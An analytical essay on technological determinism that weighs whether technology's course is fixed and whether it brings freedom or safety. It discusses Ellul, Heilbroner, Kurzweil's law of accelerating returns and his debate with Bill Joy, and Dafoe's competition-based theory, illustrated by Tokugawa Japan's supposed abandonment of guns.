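# Technological determinism and political agency: can technology's course be relied on to produce freedom or safety?

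## What technological determinism claims and what it leaves open

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic, shapes society, or both. Its best-known slogan comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Economists, historians and philosophers have argued ever since about whether machines have that kind of power and how much room they leave for *political agency*. Political agency is people's ability to act through states, laws, firms or movements to change which technologies they build and how they use them.

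Much of the political interest lies in an inference that people draw from determinism. It has three steps:

1. Which technologies arrive, and in what order, hardly depends on anyone's choices (the *claim about the course*).
2. The course that technology follows leads to more freedom or more safety (the *claim about the outcome*).
3. Therefore people can leave politics aside.

The investor Peter Thiel, who rejects this reasoning, calls it *technological utopianism*.

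### Two separate claims

A person can accept the first step and deny the second. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts both. He expects technical progress to accelerate under its own power and to do mostly good. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul agreed that nobody steers technology but thought the result was a disaster. His subject was *la technique*. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a work of political theory, quotes his definition of it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Ellul held that technique follows its own laws and that people lose whatever independence it gains: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." The investor Evan Zimmerman (2026) recalls that Ellul compared modern man to Esau, selling freedom for goods and services, and names Ted Kaczynski as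 Ellul's most famous intellectual heir. Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with bombs, thought reform was hopeless and called for a revolution against industrial society as a whole.

Kurzweil and Ellul could in principle predict all the same machines for the next fifty years and still disagree about whether to welcome them. One can also think that technology's course is largely fixed but its political result is open. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), believed that productive technology advances in a set order, but he would not predict whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar".

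| Technology's course | Where it leads | Who has held this |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Mostly to good | Kurzweil |
| Fixed | To the loss of freedom | Ellul, Kaczynski |
| Fixed in its broad order | Politically open | Heilbroner |
| Open | Depends on what people decide | Thiel, the social constructivists |

The constructivists in the last row are sociologists and historians who explain technologies by the choices, interests and ideas of the groups that made them.

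Both claims together do not establish the conclusion unless the good result would come whatever people did politically, which is a much stronger claim than that it tends to come. Suppose that factories eventually brought workers the vote because factory workers could organise and strike. Technology would then have led to freedom through politics, and workers would not have won the vote by simply waiting for the machinery to liberate them.

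The second step also conflates freedom with safety. In this debate, people are free when neither the state nor private powers coerce them and when they have a say in how they are governed. Safety is a low chance of catastrophic harm, such as a nuclear war or an engineered epidemic. One can rise while the other falls. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) discusses Winner's example of nuclear power based on plutonium. Because thieves could make weapons from the fuel, a country that relied on it would come under pressure to watch its citizens more closely, and so would give up civil liberties for safety. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that this forecast had not come true: uranium had not run short, and the modest recycling of spent fuel had led to no such restrictions. They still think the form of the argument deserves attention, since a society that adopts a technology may be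 choosing far more than the device.

Technology can also increase freedom while reducing safety. In 1974 and 1975 molecular biologists briefly suspended part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers. Winner reports that people at their meetings warned that high-school chemistry students might soon be able to use the necessary techniques. A country that let anyone do such work without permission would be freer in one respect and less safe. Evidence that technology has made people freer is therefore not evidence that it has made them safer, and the two claims need separate tests.

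### How strong a determinism?

Heilbroner's article still sets out the parts of the doctrine most clearly. He first asked whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and cautiously answered that it does. Inventors working independently often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Most advances look incremental in retrospect, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can also predict, in general terms, some of what will be possible decades ahead.

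Heilbroner saw two constraints behind these signs. An age can build only what its knowledge allows and what its industries can make. A working steam engine required some understanding of steam, but also someone able to cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting piston to cylinder. Heilbroner called Charles Babbage's calculating machine "a machine born too soon". Many other industries have to change before a new machine comes into general use, and that takes capital, which accumulates slowly.

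He did not claim to have proved any of this. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he conceded that it is easy in hindsight to mistake earlier events for causes. He also limited the thesis to production, and to societies that want to develop it. Within those limits, he still thought society had a good deal of influence over where technical effort goes. For example, the system of interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither. It succeeded in America, mainly because of government support, expensive labour and the absence of guilds.

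Heilbroner's second question was how machines affect the society that uses them. The hand-mill suited skilled craftsmen who worked at home or in small shops and kept their own hours. The steam-mill needed less-skilled workers, gathered at one site on a strict timetable, with managers over them. He thought the technology does impose this organization of work, but does not settle who owns the mill. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, yet its technical base was much like that of old-fashioned capitalism. Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*.

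Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from the philosopher William James. It treats technology as one powerful cause among several, whereas hard determinism treats it as the cause that decides the rest. Winner divides the strongest version into two hypotheses. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and the second is that technical change is the single most important source of social change. Few writers have defended both outright. One difficulty is that nobody knows how to separate technology's contribution from those of climate, religion, markets and everything else.

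The historian Lynn White credited the stirrup with bringing about feudalism. In his account, it let an armoured rider fight at full force without falling off. Such riders were expensive to train and equip, so society reorganised around landed warriors who could bear the cost. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup may have had this effect among the Franks but had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. The effect also depended on other conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

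They draw from this a distinction close to Heilbroner's. As a theory of *society*, determinism addresses a good question, because technology plainly does affect how people live together, but it often gives an oversimplified answer. They think determinism is simply mistaken as a theory of *technology*, which holds that technical change comes from outside society. They also think this mistake is harmful, because people who believe that technology just changes will concentrate on adapting to it and give up trying to shape it. All three are soft determinists about society, but Heilbroner, unlike the other two, held that the broad sequence of productive technology is fixed, which is a version of the claim about technology's course.

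### Choice without control

Winner uses *autonomous technology* as a general label for beliefs that technology has escaped human direction, a notion he takes mainly from Ellul. People evidently make every decision about technology, and Winner calls the idea "patently bizarre" on its surface, but he devotes a book to explaining why so many sensible people have held it. His answer, which owes a good deal to Marx, is that individual choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. He takes the case of a supertanker that breaks up and spreads oil along a coast. Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of such ships and naval architects designed them, but Winner writes of the public at large that "we do not remember having been consulted." The conditions for the wreck came from decades of partial adjustments by people with other things on their minds.

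On this account, people can have a great deal of agency, but it is unevenly spread, and no one exercises it over technology as a whole. A few people make choices that bind many others, and most people inherit their technology much as they inherit their language.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for the way technical systems change as they grow. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he criticised older histories in which machines develop through engineering alone and then have a "social impact", and urged historians to study technical and social arrangements as one system. He found both determinism and constructivism inadequate and offered momentum as a middle position, according to *Does Technology Drive History?*, The Frailest Thing's review of a 1994 volume of essays on determinism. A young system is fairly open to social influence,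 but an old one is harder to change because it has factories, trained staff, laws and customers attached to it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, gave the example of American cities, where a dense centre for pedestrians became hard to get once people had built spread-out cities around the car. If Hughes is right, the claim about the course may be false of a technology in its first decade and close to true in its fifth.

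These writers mean different things by determinism, and in 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the meanings into three. In the *normative* sense, a society has let efficiency and productivity displace its other standards of judgement, so that technology appears to rule. Ellul's complaint is largely of this kind. In the *unintended consequences* sense, technology has effects its makers neither foresaw nor controlled, as with Winner's tanker. In the *nomological* sense, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one path of development, and society has to adjust to it. Bimber thought only the nomological sense should be called determinism. Under the other two, a society could stop putting efficiency first, and people who failed to foresee an effect might do better next time. The first step of the three-step inference requires something close to the nomological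 sense, but much of the evidence people offer for that step supports only the two weaker senses.

### How "determinist" became an insult

From the 1980s, constructivists challenged Ellul's generation. As Dafoe recalls their objection, a close look at any episode reveals no "machine", only people with interests and ideas, many of whom had no notion of what the finished bicycle or aeroplane would look like. When Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, hoping to explain large and persistent trends such as the steady growth in computing power, his department told him that technological determinism was a straw man that nobody serious defended. The media scholar John Durham Peters, in *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, counts the term among the academic insults that name "doctrines that nobody believes", which scholars invent and attribute to their opponents. He worries that the charge closes off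 large questions about technology before anyone has tried to answer them.

Dafoe thinks the two camps were working at different scales. Researchers who use interviews and archives to study how engineers settled on a design find contingency everywhere, but those sources are poorly suited to explaining why a trend continues for decades through thousands of such decisions. This seems right, but a trend's smoothness over decades does not show that nobody could have changed it. Dafoe later tries to explain what sustains such trends, arguing that military and economic competition holds societies to them.

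Constructivists never won the argument outside universities, as the historian G. Pascal Zachary points out about artificial intelligence in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). His main example is a video lecture from October 2025 in which the American senator Bernie Sanders treated it as settled that AI would transform the country. Zachary reads this as determinism, and it more or less is determinism about the technology's course. But Sanders went on to demand a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and public health insurance for all. Nobody who thought the outcome was fixed would make those demands, so he accepted the first step of the inference but rejected the third.

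### What "inevitable" means

Technological determinism concerns whether technology's course would have been different if people had decided differently. It has little to do with the determinism of the free-will debate, which is the thesis that every event, including every human decision, follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. Even if that thesis is true, a government's decision to ban a weapon might still prevent the weapon from existing. Technology's course would then depend on choices, even though those choices had causes of their own. A believer in free will can therefore accept technological determinism as easily as anyone else. Winner notes that even Marx never argued that free choice was impossible, only that people seldom have occasion to choose their society's productive technology.

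A second, more harmful ambiguity is that "inevitable" can mean either that a technology will arrive sooner or later, or that it will arrive at about a particular time. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whom Winner quotes, made the second claim. Impressed by how often inventors duplicated one another's work, he concluded that it hardly mattered to society at large who invented the telephone. It would be Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray in 1876, "or someone else in 1877 or 1878", or perhaps somebody as early as 1875. Heilbroner claimed less. He believed that technologies arrive in a sequence, but expressly declined to offer "future timetables of technical discovery".

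Timing mattered much more for nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Germany in December 1938, than for the telephone. In August 1945, after the news of Hiroshima, the physicist Werner Heisenberg argued to his fellow prisoners that Hahn bore no special guilt, since Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found fission "a few years later". This may be a sound defence of Hahn, but the first bomb came less than seven years after the discovery, and a delay of even three years in the discovery would probably have put the bomb after the end of the Second World War. Someone can believe that the discovery of fission was inevitable and still think that its timing mattered a great deal.

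Even if a dangerous technology and one that protects against it are both certain to arrive eventually, people may still be able to influence which comes first.

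## Kurzweil's case that progress is inevitable and mostly benign

Ray Kurzweil argues that nobody can stop technical progress from accelerating and that this progress will mostly do good. He supports the claim about acceleration with measurements of computing power going back to the 1890s, and the claim about benefits with arguments about how people and markets respond to danger.

### The law of accelerating returns

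Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns* holds that technological progress grows exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. For instance, engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use computers to design better ones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats this positive feedback as a feature of all evolution, including biological evolution. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by 2001 a comparable change took only a few years. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which strengthens the feedback.

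Kurzweil calls any particular method a *paradigm* and says that its performance follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of his best-known book, gives the example of vacuum tubes. In the 1950s engineers shrank the tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already selling in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. *Moore's law*, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that it would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over.

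Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second each machine could perform for every $1,000 it cost, at constant prices. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling about every year by 2001.

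He then extends the law to technology in general. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years gives nearly 15,000 years' worth in a century, and Kurzweil thinks the doubling is itself speeding up. But while computing speed can be measured in instructions per second, nobody has a measure of progress that covers antibiotics, the web and the wheel.

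The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, objects that such growth cannot last in practice and that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". He starts from Kurzweil's remark that the world would make twenty years of progress by 2014 and twenty more in the next seven years. If each block after that took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit in before 2028. But Kurzweil does not claim this. He says that growth rates will stay finite, and if the rate doubles every decade, the block after the seven-year one takes more than four years, rather than three and a half.

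### The model behind the law

Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assume that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to *W*. Assume also that people add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Then

dW/dt = kW, which gives W = W₀e^(kt).

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. To explain why the doubling time shrank, Kurzweil adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(ct). The equation becomes

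dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W, which gives W = W₀·exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)].

The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. Because of an algebra error, his essay prints a different solution, which simplifies to an exponential of *t* squared, whose growth rate rises only linearly. His assumptions do yield a double exponential, and so does the curve he fitted to the data on the 49 machines.

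Computing power per dollar later grew more slowly than that curve predicted. Extended forward, the curve implies that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives the actual increase as about 11,200-fold, with a doubling roughly every sixteen months. That is still very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. His new graph, which runs from 1939 to 2023, shows a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was still exponential but no longer showed the acceleration that had seemed the more remarkable finding.

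### Ideas that get harder to find

The model also assumes that doubling what people know exactly doubles the rate at which they learn more. Economists who study growth usually write a more general equation:

dW/dt = kW^φ

Here φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. Kurzweil's model sets it at exactly 1, the only value at which constant effort produces exponential growth. If φ is below 1, perhaps because researchers found the easy ideas first, constant effort still increases knowledge, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With φ at one half, for example, knowledge eventually grows in proportion to the square of time. If φ is above 1, knowledge in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date.

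The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the research effort behind Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip makers had kept doubling the density of their chips about every two years, or about 35 percent growth a year, but doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by nearly 7 percent a year. These figures imply that φ is about 0.8. If the industry had held its research effort at its early-1970s level, then by the same equation the doubling time would have risen from two years to about eight by the mid-2010s.

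A smooth curve can thus result when research effort grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If effort grows at a steady rate *c*, the equation settles into exponential growth at the rate c/(1 − φ).

Kurzweil has a fair answer to this, since his own account includes rising spending. Better chips brought in more money, and chip makers put some of it into research. But this makes his law depend on firms and governments continuing to increase their spending, which is a choice people make. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who thought Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals", but Kurzweil thinks something deeper is at work. Bloom and colleagues do not settle which of them is right, but they show that progress would have slowed without a very large and growing number of researchers.

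Critics have also accused Kurzweil of selecting his data. The charge mostly concerns another of his graphs, which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows the gaps between them shrinking steadily. He replied by plotting fifteen lists compiled by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found much the same trend. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to fit the line, but all fifteen lists probably share a bias, because people remember and record more of the recent past. Selection is less of a problem for the computing data. A machine may become famous partly because it is unusually fast for its price, so the choice of 49 famous machines could affect the exact shape of the curve, but it could not produce the enormous fall in the cost of computing.

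### Could anyone have stopped it?

Kurzweil knows that investment drives technological progress, and he thinks competition forces firms to invest. When his company sold speech-recognition software, each version was slightly more intelligent than the last and sold better. The previous version would fetch perhaps a quarter of the current price, and the company could not give away the one before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed very close in quality, and firms that fell behind went out of business. To stop the progression, he writes, people "would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

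Kurzweil makes the same argument about political opposition. He compares ethical disputes, such as the one over stem cells, to stones in a stream that research flows around. He sees the work toward machines with human intelligence as thousands of companies each developing the next version of a product, with each step making sense by itself, rather than as one laboratory's radical project. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he adds that information technology kept growing smoothly through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. He compares this growth to a gas, whose pressure and temperature physicists can predict very reliably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

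The comparison with a gas explains why a chaotic industry can have a smooth trend, but it does not show that the trend is beyond anyone's control. A physicist who can predict the pressure of a gas can also change it by moving a piston. Governments have sometimes had similar influence over computing. Three of the five kinds of machine Kurzweil uses to illustrate his curve did work for governments: the calculators of the 1890 US census, a British wartime codebreaker and the computers of the first space launches. The Second World War may have left the trend undisturbed partly because governments at war badly wanted faster calculation.

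Even Kurzweil allows for an exception to inevitable progress. *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, quotes him as writing that the forces behind progress will keep growing "short of a worldwide totalitarian state". The blogger, a libertarian who wants faster medical research, doubts that research blocked in one country will always move to another, argues that people have to fight for the freedom to do it, and finds "a curious kind of passivity" in Kurzweil's book. Peter Thiel similarly objects that people may stop working for a future they regard as inevitable.

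### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts concern AI. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a *Turing test*, meaning that a person exchanging text with it could not tell it from a human, and he has kept to that date since. He expects what he calls the *Singularity* around 2045, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He borrows the term from mathematics and physics as a metaphor for a change too great for present minds to comprehend.

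In 2005 many critics thought these dates absurdly early. AI's progress since then has fit Kurzweil's forecasts much better than theirs. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil points out that AI had mastered the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go, and had gone on to write essays and pass bar exams. He writes that these breakthroughs came sooner than even experts had expected. He did not yet count the Turing test as passed. The rules he agreed to in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor are much harder than those of other versions.

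Kurzweil's predictions outside computing have been less accurate. Around 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but the actual gains were far smaller. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases in the second decade of the century. He also argued in 2001 that the economic growth of the 1990s was not a bubble, and that share prices ought to triple once investors understood exponential growth.

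These failures all fit a warning from Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters in *Technology Review*, he had argued that exponential change stops where people start to use the technology. He asked whether word processors running on millions of transistors had helped anyone to write better than Socrates or Descartes. Socrates wrote nothing, but the point is sound. A drug has to work in human bodies and pass trials that take years, and cheaper transistors do little to shorten them. Dertouzos was less prescient about machine intelligence, where he saw no basis for predicting either success or failure.

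If Kurzweil's dates for AI prove right, his record will support the claim that one can predict the pace of the technology, but it will not show that the result is good. AI could advance on his schedule whether it went on to cure most diseases or to kill most people.

### The exchange with Bill Joy

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted Kurzweil's forecasts but posed the most serious challenge to his optimism. Joy met Kurzweil at a conference, where he got part of an unpublished book that left him uneasy and led him to write *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) for *Wired*. The essay discussed genetic engineering, nanotechnology (manipulating matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Each could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread without limit. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials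 and large facilities, but Joy thought these technologies would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals.

Joy did not believe defences would solve the problem. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic alternative was *relinquishment*, or deliberately giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. His precedent was the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. American leaders had realised that the weapons would take great effort to develop but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Joy admitted that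 his proposal would be much harder to police, since companies were developing the new technologies for profit. It would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy.

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers, and in debates he usually defended Joy against people who thought they were a century away. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, warns that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He objected to Joy's remedy, mainly because it was too broad. He argued that giving up all technology, as Ted Kaczynski demanded, was neither desirable nor possible. He thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was hardly more realistic, because nanotechnology was the end point of a general trend towards smaller devices that countless separate projects were pursuing. Giving up such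 a field would also deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and it would drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have all the expertise.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's own model. In that model, technology accelerates because competing firms sell each generation of products and invest ever larger sums in the next. A clandestine group has no such market and far less money, so a ban that pushed research underground should slow it a great deal. Secret work might still be dangerous, especially in biology, where a small laboratory can do much with published methods, and the responsible scientists who could build defences would also fall behind. But the argument shows at most that a ban would do some harm and sometimes be evaded, which leaves open whether it would delay a technology's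 arrival.

Kurzweil did favour what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which tiny machines could not replicate without fetching codes from a secure central server. His other safeguards included regulatory oversight, professional ethics and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he acknowledged was a threat to privacy.

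Others on his side of the debate trusted such limits less. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, which wanted to use technology to overcome human limitations, put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. It argued that even narrow relinquishment would bind only cautious and well-meaning developers. The institute therefore urged open societies to stay ahead of hostile societies by developing the technologies faster, which is close to recommending an arms race.

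Five years later, Joy and Kurzweil agreed on one case. American scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people, and the US government had published its full genome in an open database. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected to the publication in *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* article. The Foresight Institute reprinted their call for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Kurzweil was thus willing to restrict specific knowledge when the danger was clear.

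### Defences, markets and human values

Kurzweil believes technology will remain mostly benign largely because he expects defences to grow along with dangers. His example is computer viruses, which people at first feared would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers developed a kind of immune system against them, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but Kurzweil thinks this strengthens his case, because people would respond far more vigorously to a self-replicating threat that did. That stronger response is his conjecture, since the example shows only how people dealt with one mild threat.

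Kurzweil's own discussion of biological viruses counts against this view. In 2005 he proposed a rapid-response system that would sequence a new virus and quickly produce a medicine against it. "We have the knowledge to create such a system," he wrote, "but we have not done so." He was asking Congress for the money to build it, which suggests that technological progress does not bring protection automatically.

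He has less to offer on AI. Asked in 2005 what would protect people from a pathological AI, he answered that only a still more intelligent AI could. When his imaginary questioner asked what would happen if that one were unfriendly too, he replied that history shows the more intelligent civilisation prevailing. Even if this is true, it is reassuring only if the more intelligent side is also the kinder one.

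Kurzweil also argued that AI would share human values, a claim that Hibbard (2005) sets out and disputes in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil expected AI to be so closely built into human bodies and brains that it would "reflect our values because it will be us". He thought an "open free-market system" was the best way to bring this about and opposed secret government programmes to control AI. The idea is that customers choose the products that serve them, so competition among AI developers favours systems that do what people want.

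Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked "which of us?" He argued that the wealthy and powerful would get the technology first, and that unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons reflect human values because people build and control them, yet nobody proposes leaving them to an open market. Hibbard also noted that Kurzweil had just asked for controls on the influenza genome. He believed AI was more dangerous than a virus and therefore needed at least as much regulation.

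I find no good reply to this in Kurzweil's argument about markets.

Buyers reward a product that serves them but have much weaker reasons to care about its risks to everyone else. A customer who wants a more capable system may buy it even if it slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe, because strangers would bear almost all the harm.

Kurzweil holds that technology's course is fixed and the outcome probably good, but he does not conclude that people can leave politics aside. Joy reports that he gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". In both 2000 and 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written", and that people had no choice but to work hard at applying technology to human values. In his 2024 book he promises a profoundly better life by 2045 if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges,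 and says that human survival is in question if they fail. He also credits computing and communications with a pervasive trend towards democracy, though he notes that the same tools amplify destructive impulses.

He still opposes political attempts to slow the technology. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that he did not sign because the criterion was too vague to be practical and a delay would hold up advances in medicine, education and renewable energy. He also argued that companies or nations that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that did not. He wanted to deal with the safety concerns in "a more tailored way", but he did not say what that would involve, apart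 from mentioning the ethical guidelines he had helped to draft at a conference in 2017.

Kurzweil's point about falling behind is a weaker claim than the inevitability he argued for in 2001, when he said that stopping progress would mean repealing capitalism. In 2023 he called the obstacle "a serious coordination problem", and governments have sometimes solved such problems by agreeing on rules and checking that others follow them.

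## The case that competition forces technology's course

In 2023 Kurzweil warned that countries which paused AI would fall behind those that did not. He was relying on an idea that Allan Dafoe had developed into a theory called *military-economic adaptationism*. It holds that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whichever technologies give an advantage, so that in the long run they have little choice about adopting them. The theory requires only that societies have rivals, not that progress accelerate or do good.

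### How the mechanism works

Opponents of determinism like to say that a technology merely opens a door, and that nobody has to walk through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he agrees about the door, but that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His argument runs as follows:

1. A new technology makes something possible, and at first most groups can ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes that group richer or stronger.
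3. This group competes with others for land, trade or capital, and starts to win.
4. The others copy it, or they lose their resources to it.

Competition can spread a technology even if nobody likes the result. A people that hates factories may build them because the country next door has them.

These steps explain the spread of technologies better than their invention. Rivalry gives people a reason to look for new weapons and machines, but it does not determine what they will find. Dafoe makes a separate argument, based on cost, about when inventions happen. The main ideas behind neural networks existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once it was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, someone was very likely to show what the ideas could do. He concludes that people can hasten or delay a breakthrough only a little.

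Dafoe describes several levels of selection, one above another. What two friends build this afternoon depends mostly on their own ideas. To spread a new kind of art across the world, they would need money and would have to avoid provoking too many powerful people. For whole societies, economic competition limits which ways of living can support themselves, and war limits which can survive attack by neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment at the top, because a society could defeat every rival and still ruin the land that feeds it. Selection at the upper levels is often slow, and until it takes effect, people can live in ways that competition would not reward.

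Dafoe takes his British example from Thomas Hughes. Britain long relied on small, locally controlled power stations, which suited its ideas about democracy but cost more than a national system. Dafoe says Britain kept them until the Second World War made the extra cost excessive. But Parliament set up a board to build a national grid in 1926, so the cost had changed minds well before that war.

Societies seldom wait for defeat before adopting a technology they need to compete. Dafoe calls this *vicarious selection*, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel, where a failed design does little harm, instead of crashing one plane after another. A government can likewise foresee that its army would lose without rifles and buy them, so anticipating a defeat can have much the same effect as suffering one.

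This helps explain why close-up studies mostly find people making choices. A researcher who reads the papers of the ministry that bought the rifles will find officials with theories and ambitions, perhaps a belief in national greatness, but no record of an invasion. Wars are rare enough that a study of one decade can easily miss them, though they are common over several centuries. Dafoe compares the historians who dismissed determinism to scientists who know that wind and thrown rocks make waves, and scoff at a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern, even if nobody can yet explain it.

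Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely does not base its housing policy on fear of France. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a great deal, but he still thinks politicians in almost any country can win support for reform by saying that an adversary is getting ahead.

Anticipation also makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe can call it selection when a country adopts a technology after losing a war, and vicarious selection when it does so in peacetime. Officials may also misjudge the threat, and then their beliefs matter more than the actual balance of power. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks some Darwinian account of culture is quite likely true, but denies that this would require social scientists to change their practices substantially. A theory of selection can be correct over five centuries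 without explaining much about any particular decision.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe looked for a cleaner test in a society that had turned away from what it needed to compete. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 until the 1860s. In his telling, Japan had firearms at the start of this period and then "uninvented" them. The shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, stayed at the top of a feudal society that wanted little to do with foreigners.

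In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived to open Japan to trade. His steamships gave off black smoke and moved against the wind without sails. Perry demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He told them he would return in a year with more ships to finish the negotiations.

Fifteen years of turmoil followed. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, reformers restored the emperor as the head of government and set out to learn everything they could from the West. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war. In Dafoe's view, the Japanese really had chosen their own way of life, but they could keep it only as long as Western powers did not force another on them.

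The most striking part of this story, the forgotten guns, is largely a myth. A 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularized it. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject it for lack of evidence. A 1588 edict did order villagers to surrender their firearms and swords. But its second article mentioned only swords, and its main purpose was to stop villagers from wearing them, because swords marked out the warrior class.

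Villagers kept many guns. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687 they had more than 1,000, while the domain's warriors had 200. Villagers used their guns for hunting and for keeping boar and deer off the crops. After an uprising in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor promptly gave them back. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other in later disputes. Protesters brought guns but fired them as signals.

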